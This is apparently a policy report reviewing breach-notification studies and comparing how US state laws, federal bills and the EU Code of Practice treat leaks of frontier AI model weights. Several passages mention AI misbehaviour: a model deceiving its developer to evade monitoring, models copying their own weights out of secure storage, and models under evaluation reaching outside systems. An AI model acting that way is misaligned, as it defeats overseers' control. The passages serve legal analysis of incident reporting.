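The best-known estimate comes from Romanosky and colleagues. They collected half-yearly data on identity-theft complaints to the FTC from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. States adopted breach-notice laws at different times, so they could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that didn't yet. They also adjusted for income, unemployment, general fraud complaints and other credit laws.

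In the draft with the full method, breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 5.7 per cent on average, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10 per cent. The abstract of the published version gives 6.1 per cent. An earlier version, with data only up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2 per cent, as Schneier notes in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. Complaints are an imperfect measure of identity theft because people who receive a breach letter may be more likely to complain, which would hide part of the laws' benefit. The researchers adjusted for this using the number of newspaper stories about identity theft in each state, and the result held.

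They found no extra benefit from stricter laws, but they didn't test the acquisition trigger on its own. They counted a law as strict only if it had that trigger, covered government bodies as well as businesses, and let individuals sue.

Kesari did estimate each provision's effect separately, using complaints to the FTC up to 2020. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, choosing the weights so that the average closely matched the adopting state's complaint rate before the change. He then estimated the provision's effect as the gap between the two rates after the change.

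| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Any breach-notice law | 5.6 per cent lower |
| Notice to a state regulator | 9.6 per cent lower |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | 7.7 per cent lower |
| Fixed deadline for notice | 9.3 per cent lower |
| Individuals can sue | 3.4 per cent lower |
| Encrypted data covered if the thief also takes the key | 11.5 per cent lower |
| No exemption for low-risk leaks | 4.9 per cent higher |

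The last row is evidence against duties that apply regardless of harm. Kesari doubts that the extra notices caused the increase directly. He suggests that an exemption for low-risk leaks makes companies investigate their breaches and encourages them to limit the damage in advance, because they can then avoid sending notices. The extra notices may instead have led to more complaints without any more thefts, but he finds little evidence for that.

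This result is fragile. It leaves out California, which adopted its law too early for a proper comparison, and Kesari's summary of the estimates gives no margins of error. His figure for the cost of the increase, about $345 million, also looks like an error, since the formula he uses for the other provisions gives about $117 million. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, with data up to 2015, found the opposite: exemptions for low-risk leaks were associated with more identity theft, as were encryption rules and deadlines. Kesari attributes the disagreement to the different years and methods. In both studies, notice to regulators is associated with less identity theft, and the evidence is most consistent for that provision.

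Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number of breaches, their size or the later misuse of data, whatever the type of law. They suggest that inconsistent standards and poor public information may explain the failure, and that a federal law might do better. Breach counts are hard to interpret because notification laws bring to light leaks that companies used to hide, which could mask a real fall. This problem is less serious for misuse, where they also found no decrease.

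The basic duty to notify seems to have reduced identity theft by a few per cent or not at all. This is much less than the laws' sponsors hoped for, but the duty can still be worthwhile because letters are cheap compared with the losses from identity theft.

### Whether customers and investors punish companies

One argument for notice is that bad publicity makes companies invest in security. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers punish companies for breaches. In 2014 hackers stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, and a journalist broke the news that September. The researchers obtained data from a large bank on debit-card sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks.

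Since the breach affected every store, the researchers had no unaffected stores for comparison. They instead compared 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that didn't. Angry customers of the first group could easily switch to Lowe's, so sales there should have fallen further. But neither sales nor the number of visits fell further at those stores than at the others.

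However, the margin of error for sales is wide enough to include a fall of 10 per cent relative to the other stores. The estimate for visits is more precise, but a fall of about 5 per cent is still within its margin of error. The comparison would also miss a loss of customers that affected both groups of stores equally, perhaps to small local shops.

Investors don't seem to punish companies for long either. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which share prices fell by 0.6 per cent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but soon recovered. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, and a year later its quarterly profits were up 47 per cent.

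Companies may respond more to specific costs that a law imposes. Romanosky and colleagues cite 2007 research indicating that firms were investing in security after the laws passed. According to Kesari, when California legislators extended the duty to encrypted data stolen with its key, they expected few extra notices and hoped mainly to push organisations to use encryption. Kesari's largest estimated effect, a fall of 11.5 per cent, is for laws of this kind.

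### From identity theft to leaked conversations

These studies measure identity theft, breach counts, sales and share prices. None of them counts people who were exposed to blackmail, or lost a job or a marriage, because of a leak. A user whose manager reads her leaked chats about looking for other work has no reason to file an identity-theft complaint.

The identity-theft results also depend on remedies that mostly don't exist for leaked conversations. A person can freeze her credit file, and a credit reporting agency can flag a suspicious application, which may be why notifying those agencies seems to help. No institution can offer similar protection to someone whose leaked conversations reveal an affair.

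Notice could still help. A user who knows that her chats have leaked can tell her sister a secret from them before a stranger does, or recognise a blackmail message as part of the theft and take it to the police. If she has written about planning to leave a violent husband, she can leave sooner. These benefits are plausible, and for a few people they would matter far more than avoiding a financial loss, but they are guesses about behaviour that the identity-theft studies can't confirm.

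The Home Depot result may not carry over to chatbots either. Shoppers with stolen card numbers mostly got their money back, so they had little reason to hold a grudge. Chatbot users can't undo a loss of privacy, and they can switch to a competitor in minutes. But those who rely on an assistant that remembers months of conversations may be reluctant to switch.

A notice about leaked conversations can also do harm that a notice about a card number can't. If a husband opens a letter telling his wife that a mental-health chatbot has leaked her messages, he learns that she has been using one. California's statute bars companies that provide email accounts from warning users of a stolen email login by writing to that account, where the thief might read it, but it has no such precaution for a shared home. A company could send a neutral message asking the user to log in to see the details, though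 that fails for couples who share an account.

AI companies could produce some of the missing evidence. Notion could publish the share of affected members who downloaded their exposed chats. A company that has sent notices could ask recipients six months later whether they read the notice, what they did in response and whether anyone used the chats against them. California already collects a sample of each notice that goes to more than 500 residents, and it could require companies to submit the survey answers too.

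## What current laws and bills require when model weights leak

The duties described so far would not require a developer to disclose the theft of its model weights unless the thief also took personal data. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that deal with weights directly. The EU has a voluntary code that does the same, and members of Congress have proposed bills. These rules differ mainly in whether a developer must report the theft itself or only a theft that has already hurt somebody.

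Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a large AI developer in San Francisco discovers that an intruder copied the weights of its newest model to a rented server abroad. The developer locks the intruder out the same day. It has no sign that anyone has used the copy, and as far as anyone knows the theft has hurt nobody.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law's text, reproduced in the online AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident. One is unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

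The San Francisco developer therefore does not have to report the theft to California in February. If somebody uses the stolen copy in June to plan a poisoning and one person falls ill, the developer must report within 15 days of discovering that the theft led to the injury. A single minor injury is enough. The injury condition therefore affects when the state learns of a theft more than which thefts are serious enough to report.

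The developer may never learn that a stolen model has injured someone, because the thief runs the copy on other machines and the developer has no record of how it is used. If hackers disable a hospital's computers and a patient dies, investigators trying to link the death to the leak would have to establish that the hackers used an AI model, identify which one, and find out that their copy was stolen.

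The other three kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

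According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, three of the four kinds of incident require a death or injury. That is nearly right, but harm from a catastrophic risk can also be purely financial. If the stolen model attacked banks without human supervision and caused $2 billion in losses, the developer would probably have to report it even if nobody was hurt. The developer probably would not have to report it if the losses were $400 million, or if the thief directed the model at each step.

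The deception category does not require that anyone be harmed, but it applies only outside tests and only if the model's behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the San Francisco developer's model had tricked the monitoring software and copied its own weights to the server abroad, the developer might have to report that within 15 days, although it does not have to report a human spy copying the same file to the same server.

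SB 53 also requires a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has hurt somebody. If a developer learned that the thief was about to release a toxin, the 24-hour rule, read literally, would not apply until the first person was poisoned. Most developers would surely call the police anyway, and a court might read the rule more broadly.

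Two other parts of SB 53 could matter after a theft that has hurt nobody. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. A developer whose framework promises to tell the government about any theft of weights would break the law by not reporting one. SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The San Francisco developer may say nothing in February, but it would risk breaking the law by assuring customers that its weights were safe.

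### Who must report, and who can be fined

All three state laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large developers can be penalized for failing to report them. In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

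Outsiders can't easily tell which companies these definitions cover, because developers often keep their computing totals private. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as subject to it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. By that count, xAI would have had to report a theft of its weights that led to a death, but California could not have fined it for not reporting it. The list has probably grown since, as companies train new models with more computing power.

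Companies that only use, license or host somebody else's model are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But weights are often stored on other companies' machines. In October 2026, for example, intruders at Fireworks AI reached some customers' unfinished model weights. Even if those weights had belonged to a frontier model and the theft had led to a death, the model's developer, not Fireworks, would have had to report it. The developer would have depended on Fireworks to tell it about the theft.

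### How the injury condition entered California's law

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to disclose the theft or unauthorised modification of weights if it could lead to safety risks, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An amendment on 5 September limited this to incidents that had caused injury or death. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day.

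*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes to the bill made "to address opposition concerns". One narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Others raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

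The committee's analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed to the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless it is amended. The analysis does not link any of them to the injury condition, and it warns that some groups may not have had time to update their positions since the amendments.

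Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the change. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall many of the details, and his office said it could not answer questions about who had made individual edits. A spokesman said the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance and supported the bill, and Wiener talked with TechNet. These accounts do not establish who asked for the condition or what reason they gave.

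Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, argues against the condition. She told the San Francisco Public Press that exfiltration should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure. In her view, the theft leads to the injuries, so a law that requires disclosure only after injuries occur provides a warning too late.

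Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explained to the same outlet why stolen weights are dangerous. A developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests, and a stolen copy probably keeps some of those safeguards at first. But anyone with full control of the copy can remove them with further training. Woodside was not attacking the final bill, which his organisation continued to sponsor.

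The injury condition also fits poorly with the legislature's stated reasons for the law. Its findings describe incident reporting as a way to keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A stolen model that nobody has yet misused is an emerging risk, but the state may not be told about it.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* misstates the condition, quoting a version that also counts damage to, or loss of, property. The enacted wording on weights does not include property, so using a stolen model only to empty people's bank accounts would not meet the condition.

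### New York's version of 2025

New York lawmakers passed a broader disclosure requirement in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The 2025 text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. A developer had to disclose such an incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of it, or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

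The list covers several ways of losing control of weights. An employee who mistakenly posts them to a public website has released them inadvertently, and a model that copies itself to an outside server has escaped. California's wording doesn't name either event. The term "exfiltration" probably covers the escape, but a developer could argue that its own accidental release was neither access nor exfiltration.

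Under the 2025 text, an incident had to occur in a way that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but it did not have to injure anyone. The text defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

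Under this wording, whether the San Francisco developer would have had to report by 4 February depends on what it already knew about the model. If its own tests had shown that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it would be hard to deny that a theft by an unknown intruder increased the risk. If the tests had found no dangerous abilities, the developer could argue that the theft did not show any increase in risk. A developer that had tested poorly would have less evidence and so more room to avoid reporting, as a company with poor records does under Canada's privacy law.

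Still, Bill Richling, a spokesman for the bill's author, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, told the San Francisco Public Press that reportable incidents could include "events that haven't yet led to harm".

The 2025 version also had a different scope, applying to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It counted some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model using a larger one's outputs. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

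### New York's amendment of 2026

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but criticised its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in her signing memorandum, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened a veto if legislators did not accept California's text. They settled on a mixture of the bill and California's text, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

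New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the 2025 article and adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. The new definition no longer lists theft, inadvertent release or escape, and it counts unauthorised access to weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Hochul's only argument on record is about specificity, which doesn't require that change. "Theft of the model weights" is at least as specific as California's phrase, though "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" is vague.

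Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, which runs from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. This doesn't affect the San Francisco developer in February, since it has no injury to report. After the poisoning in June, it would have to tell New York within three days and California within 15.

The amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the amounts in the 2025 version. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports.

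Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* identifies two limits in New York's law that California's SB 53 does not have. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model that a company trains and uses only in Texas, New York's law would therefore not apply unless the thief then ran the copy in New York. SB 53 has no express geographic limit, so it may apply to developers outside California.

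The department may also be able to learn of thefts through the disclosure statement that large developers must file. The statement must contain whatever information the new office requires, and the department can make rules to carry out the law, so it could perhaps ask whether anyone has stolen a developer's weights. However, developers need only renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially or the model changes hands. A developer could also object that asking about theft gets around the injury condition that the legislature chose.

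### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Law firms describe its rule on weights differently. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists "unauthorized access to model weights" as a reportable event without mentioning injury, but McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* includes the condition that the access results in death or bodily injury.

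McDonald Hopkins is right, because SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines the incident in the same words as California and New York. Relying on the shorter summary would lead a compliance officer to report thefts that the statute doesn't cover, which would do no legal harm, but it might lead a journalist or legislator to believe that Illinois had closed a gap that remains open.

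In Illinois, developers must report an incident to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The maximum penalties match New York's and apply only to large developers.

The law mainly adds an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and checks compliance with the rules on safety frameworks, including those on securing unreleased weights. If the San Francisco developer lost its weights because it had ignored its own security procedures, the auditor might record that as a material deviation, and the developer would have to publish the report, with redactions. The public could therefore learn of the theft even if it hurt no one, but perhaps a year late and without the important details.

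### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU also starts from a definition based on harm. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes such a risk when a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft that nobody has exploited does not obviously lead to any of these.

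Companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Measure 9.3 of its safety and security chapter gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". Self-exfiltration means that a model copies itself out of the developer's control. Companies have ten days to report a death. If the San Francisco developer had signed the code, it would have to tell the AI Office by 6 February.

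A signatory could try to avoid the five-day deadline, which applies to serious incidents, by arguing that a theft without consequences is a "near miss" rather than a serious incident as the Act defines one. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al.) mentions near misses alongside serious incidents as something companies should consider when they identify risks and review their safety frameworks.

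This argument is weak because it would make the words about exfiltration nearly redundant. Thefts that had led to deaths or serious damage would be reportable without them. The code's preamble also supports the broader reading. It calls for an interpretation focused on assessing and reducing systemic risks, and notes that information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often lost by the time a company learns of it. It adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

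Some companies, including Meta, declined to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025. They have a stronger argument for not reporting a leak because they are bound only by the AI Act. They must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but they have not agreed that exfiltration alone counts as one.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not just for missing a deadline in the code. If a signatory waited three weeks to report stolen weights, the Commission would have to show that the delay broke the Act's reporting duty, which would depend on whether the theft was a serious incident. It might find it easier to enforce the Act's requirement that the model have adequate cybersecurity. A successful theft is at least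 some evidence that the security was inadequate, so a company may hesitate to report one.

### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a July 2026 House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its definition of a critical safety incident is close to California's. But in the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the item on weights ends after "the model weights of a frontier model", without California's clause about death or bodily injury. The item on loss of control also omits that clause.

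Under this wording, the San Francisco developer would have to report the theft to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by 4 February. The deadline is 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The rule for imminent danger would work better than California's, because the theft would already count as an incident. If the developer learned in May that the thief was about to release a toxin, it would have to tell the police within 24 hours.

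Removing seven words from California's definition also makes the reporting duty much wider. Unauthorised access alone now triggers a report, so a developer might have to tell the government about an engineer who opened a weights file without permission but copied nothing.

The penalties could also be higher. Any frontier developer, large or not, that breaks the rule could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If the San Francisco developer failed to report for 30 days after its deadline, it could owe up to $30 million, while New York could fine it no more than $1 million for a first offence. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue for the penalties themselves.

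The bill would also override the states' reporting rules. For weight leaks alone, the federal government would receive more reports than the states do now, although federal preemption of state AI laws usually worries people who want strict regulation. California, New York and Illinois already partly allow federal rules to replace their own, because developers can comply with a federal reporting rule instead if the state designates it as equivalent or stricter.

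The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to introduce it again. If it is enacted, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the reporting system, and developers could not file through it until it was ready.

Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report and would also cover credible attempts. If the San Francisco developer had stopped the intruder before they reached the weights, it might still have to report under this bill, though probably not under the FRONTIER Act.

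The commitments in the White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, are voluntary, so they do not legally require developers to report a theft of model weights.

The state laws face a federal threat even if Congress does nothing. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. If a challenge succeeded before Congress passed a replacement, developers might have no duty under US frontier AI law to report even a theft that led to someone's death.

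### The rules compared

The last column applies to a theft like the San Francisco developer's, which it discovers before anyone has misused the model.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Trigger for weights | Deadline | Who must report | Maximum penalty | Theft found before misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery | Frontier developers | $1 million per violation, large developers only | No report |
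| New York RAISE Act as passed in 2025, since replaced | Theft, inadvertent release, escape and similar events that show an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours from learning of it or reasonable belief | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | $10 million, then $30 million | Report if the evidence shows an increased risk |
| New York RAISE Act as amended in 2026, in force from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Frontier developers with models in New York | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | No report |
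| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | No report |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary, with fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights by a person or by the model itself | 5 days | Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, for breaking the Act | Report, on the better reading |
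| FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Frontier developers | $1 million per violation per day | Report |

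## Defining a reportable leak of model weights

A law on leaked weights must specify which events count as a leak, which models it covers, whether harm must occur before the developer has to report, and how sure the developer must be that a leak happened. Current laws and bills differ on all but the last. In each leak that has become public, the weights got out through someone other than the company that trained the model.

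### Leaks of weights since 2023

In February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. The leaker didn't need to break into Meta's systems, because Meta had already sent copies to outsiders.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that it answered much like the models of Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that each weight was stored less precisely to save space. It also carried a watermark, which can help a developer recognise its own model.

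If the same leaks happened today, neither developer would have to report them under the US frontier AI laws. Both models took far less than 10^26 operations to train, and neither leak is known to have caused injury.

The clearest recent case is the pair of intrusions at Fireworks AI in October 2026, when attackers reached some customers' unfinished weights. They may not have been looking for weights, since 杨 reports that they wanted access tokens to resell to people looking for cheap use of AI models.

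It isn't clear what "unfinished" means here. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, calls the weights incomplete. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) describes "partially created" models, which suggests that the intruders reached models still in training. An incomplete copy of a finished model usually won't run, but a full copy of a half-trained model will, and a thief with enough computing power can finish the training.

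No developer of a frontier model appears to have announced a theft of its finished weights in 2025 or 2026. Either no such theft has occurred, or the affected developers have not noticed it or have not disclosed it.

### Access, copying and release

The glossary of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. The FRONTIER Act, a bill whose text the U.S. House of Representatives published in July, lists unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration without defining them. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate House bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, has the longest list: unauthorised access, theft, attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, evidence that weights have left or are "materially compromised", and signs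 that a model is trying to move weights by itself.

The table applies the three definitions to seven events. Several entries are the likelier reading of vague wording.

| Event | EU Code | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder opens the weights file but copies nothing | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| An intruder copies part of the file | Counts | Counts | Counts if the intruder had a credible prospect of getting the rest |
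| An employee who may use the weights copies them to a home laptop | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| The developer publishes the weights by mistake | Unclear until somebody downloads them | Unclear until somebody downloads them | Probably counts |
| Security staff stop an intruder just short of the weights | A near miss | Does not count | Counts |
| A model copies its own weights to an outside server | Counts | Probably counts | Counts, even if the attempt fails |
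| A rival imitates the model by querying it | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count unless the Commerce Department adds it |

Unauthorised access to weights does less harm than unauthorised access to conversations, because a person can't memorise a trillion numbers by reading them. An engineer who opens a weights file without permission has done little damage unless she copied or changed it. An intruder who alters the weights could plant hidden behaviour in a model that millions of people use, which is a good reason for the FRONTIER Act to list modification separately.

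All three definitions count access anyway, which makes sense when access is all the developer can prove. If an intruder had access to a storage server for a week and the traffic records are missing, the developer can't tell whether a copy exists. A better rule would keep access as a trigger but excuse a developer whose records show that nothing left the server and nothing changed. The developer would then have to report the intruder but not the curious engineer. HIPAA similarly lets a hospital rebut the presumption of breach.

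People can also misuse a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights.

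None of the three definitions of a weights leak covers this incident, and they probably shouldn't, because Anthropic could end the access by closing the flaw. But an unfiltered model was open to unauthorised people for two weeks, which might interest a government more than a failed attack on a storage server. Moran's bill might cover it through a separate near-miss clause, which applies when serious harm was reasonably likely and failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a user's lack of "capability or intent".

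**Partial copies.** The two bills also define weights differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model weight is a single trained number in a frontier model, so copying a small part of the file would seem to be enough. Moran's bill covers the numbers or other internal material only if they are "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model".

A test based on whether the copy works is better than one based on its size, as Miqu shows. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about half a terabyte at four bits. The smaller file still holds a version of the whole model, which usually performs nearly as well. But investigators may know only how much data was taken. A sensible rule would therefore treat the theft as complete if that much data could have held a working compressed copy, unless the developer can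 show otherwise.

**Insiders and accidents.** The LLaMA and Miqu leaks seem to have begun with people who were allowed to have the weights. The Code's term "unauthorised actor" fits them badly, since an employee of an approved customer is authorised until he uploads the file. Its glossary does treat disgruntled employees and "accidental model leakage" as insider threats that developers should guard against, so its drafters probably meant to cover both insiders and accidents. New York's 2025 text covers accidents more simply, by listing "inadvertent release" as a separate event. Any new law should do the same, because a developer that publishes its weights by mistake loses control of them as completely as one whose weights are stolen.

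Only Moran's bill requires reports of failed thefts, and only if the developer reasonably assesses that the thief had a credible prospect of success. Large companies face so many attempted intrusions that a duty without this limit would be useless. With the limit, the reports are valuable to the government because a group that nearly reached one developer's weights may soon try the same method on another. Under the near-miss clause, a developer might also have to report that an employee left the weights on an open server over a weekend, even if nobody accessed them or tried to steal them.

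**Models that move their own weights.** The Code counts it as a leak when a model transfers its own weights out of secure storage, even if the copy goes only to another machine on the developer's network. Moran's bill also covers attempts, and models that help somebody else move weights. But it applies to behaviour or transfers "outside of a testing environment", and the wording doesn't make clear whether the behaviour or the transfer has to be outside. If it is the behaviour, a developer need not report a model that tried to move its weights out during a test.

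Such an exemption makes sense when the developer deliberately sets up the temptation in a sealed system. It is riskier when the test environment fails to contain the model. In July OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident in which models under evaluation had acted inside Hugging Face's network as well as OpenAI's own. A law could base the exemption on whether the model reached a real system it wasn't supposed to reach, wherever the attempt began.

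### Imitating a model by querying it

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could easily reach.

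The argument for treating distillation as a leak is that the result can resemble a theft. A rival gains some of the original model's abilities, and the original developer can neither monitor the new model nor block dangerous requests to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, lists distillation beside cyberattacks and biological misuse. Its only case involving Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class, was an illicit distillation.

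There are better reasons to leave distillation out. A distilled model is an imitation, usually weaker than the original, whereas stolen weights are the original. Distillation also takes time and passes through the developer's own service, so the developer has a record of the exchanges and can close the accounts. It is also hard to define as wrongdoing. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, which developers apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. Lichtenberg (2026) describes Anthropic's accusations as part of a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. If every suspected case were reportable, officials would have to decide which customers had broken a company's terms of service.

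Some thefts fall between the two. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that Xint, a security company, found a flaw in how OpenAI's systems condense long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers, from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Reasoning traces are internal material, but nobody can rebuild a model from them alone, so they would fail the test in Moran's bill. Under the Code, a developer might have to decide whether they are "associated assets" of the model.

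Moran's bill offers a reasonable way to handle such cases, because it lets the Commerce Department add kinds of incident by regulation if they relate to serious harm to national security or public safety. The department could ask for a periodic summary of very large distillation campaigns, rather than the urgent reports that stolen weights warrant.

### Which models the duty should cover

The US state laws and the FRONTIER Act determine which models they cover by the computing power used to train them. This criterion is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it has used and doesn't need to test the stolen model to find out whether it must report.

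Computing power is only a proxy for danger, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. The FRONTIER Act requires the new Under Secretary to review the computing-power threshold at least every two years and take account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. The Under Secretary may only raise the threshold, though greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower it. If a developer in 2029 can match today's best models with a tenth of the computing power, a theft of its weights may not be reportable.

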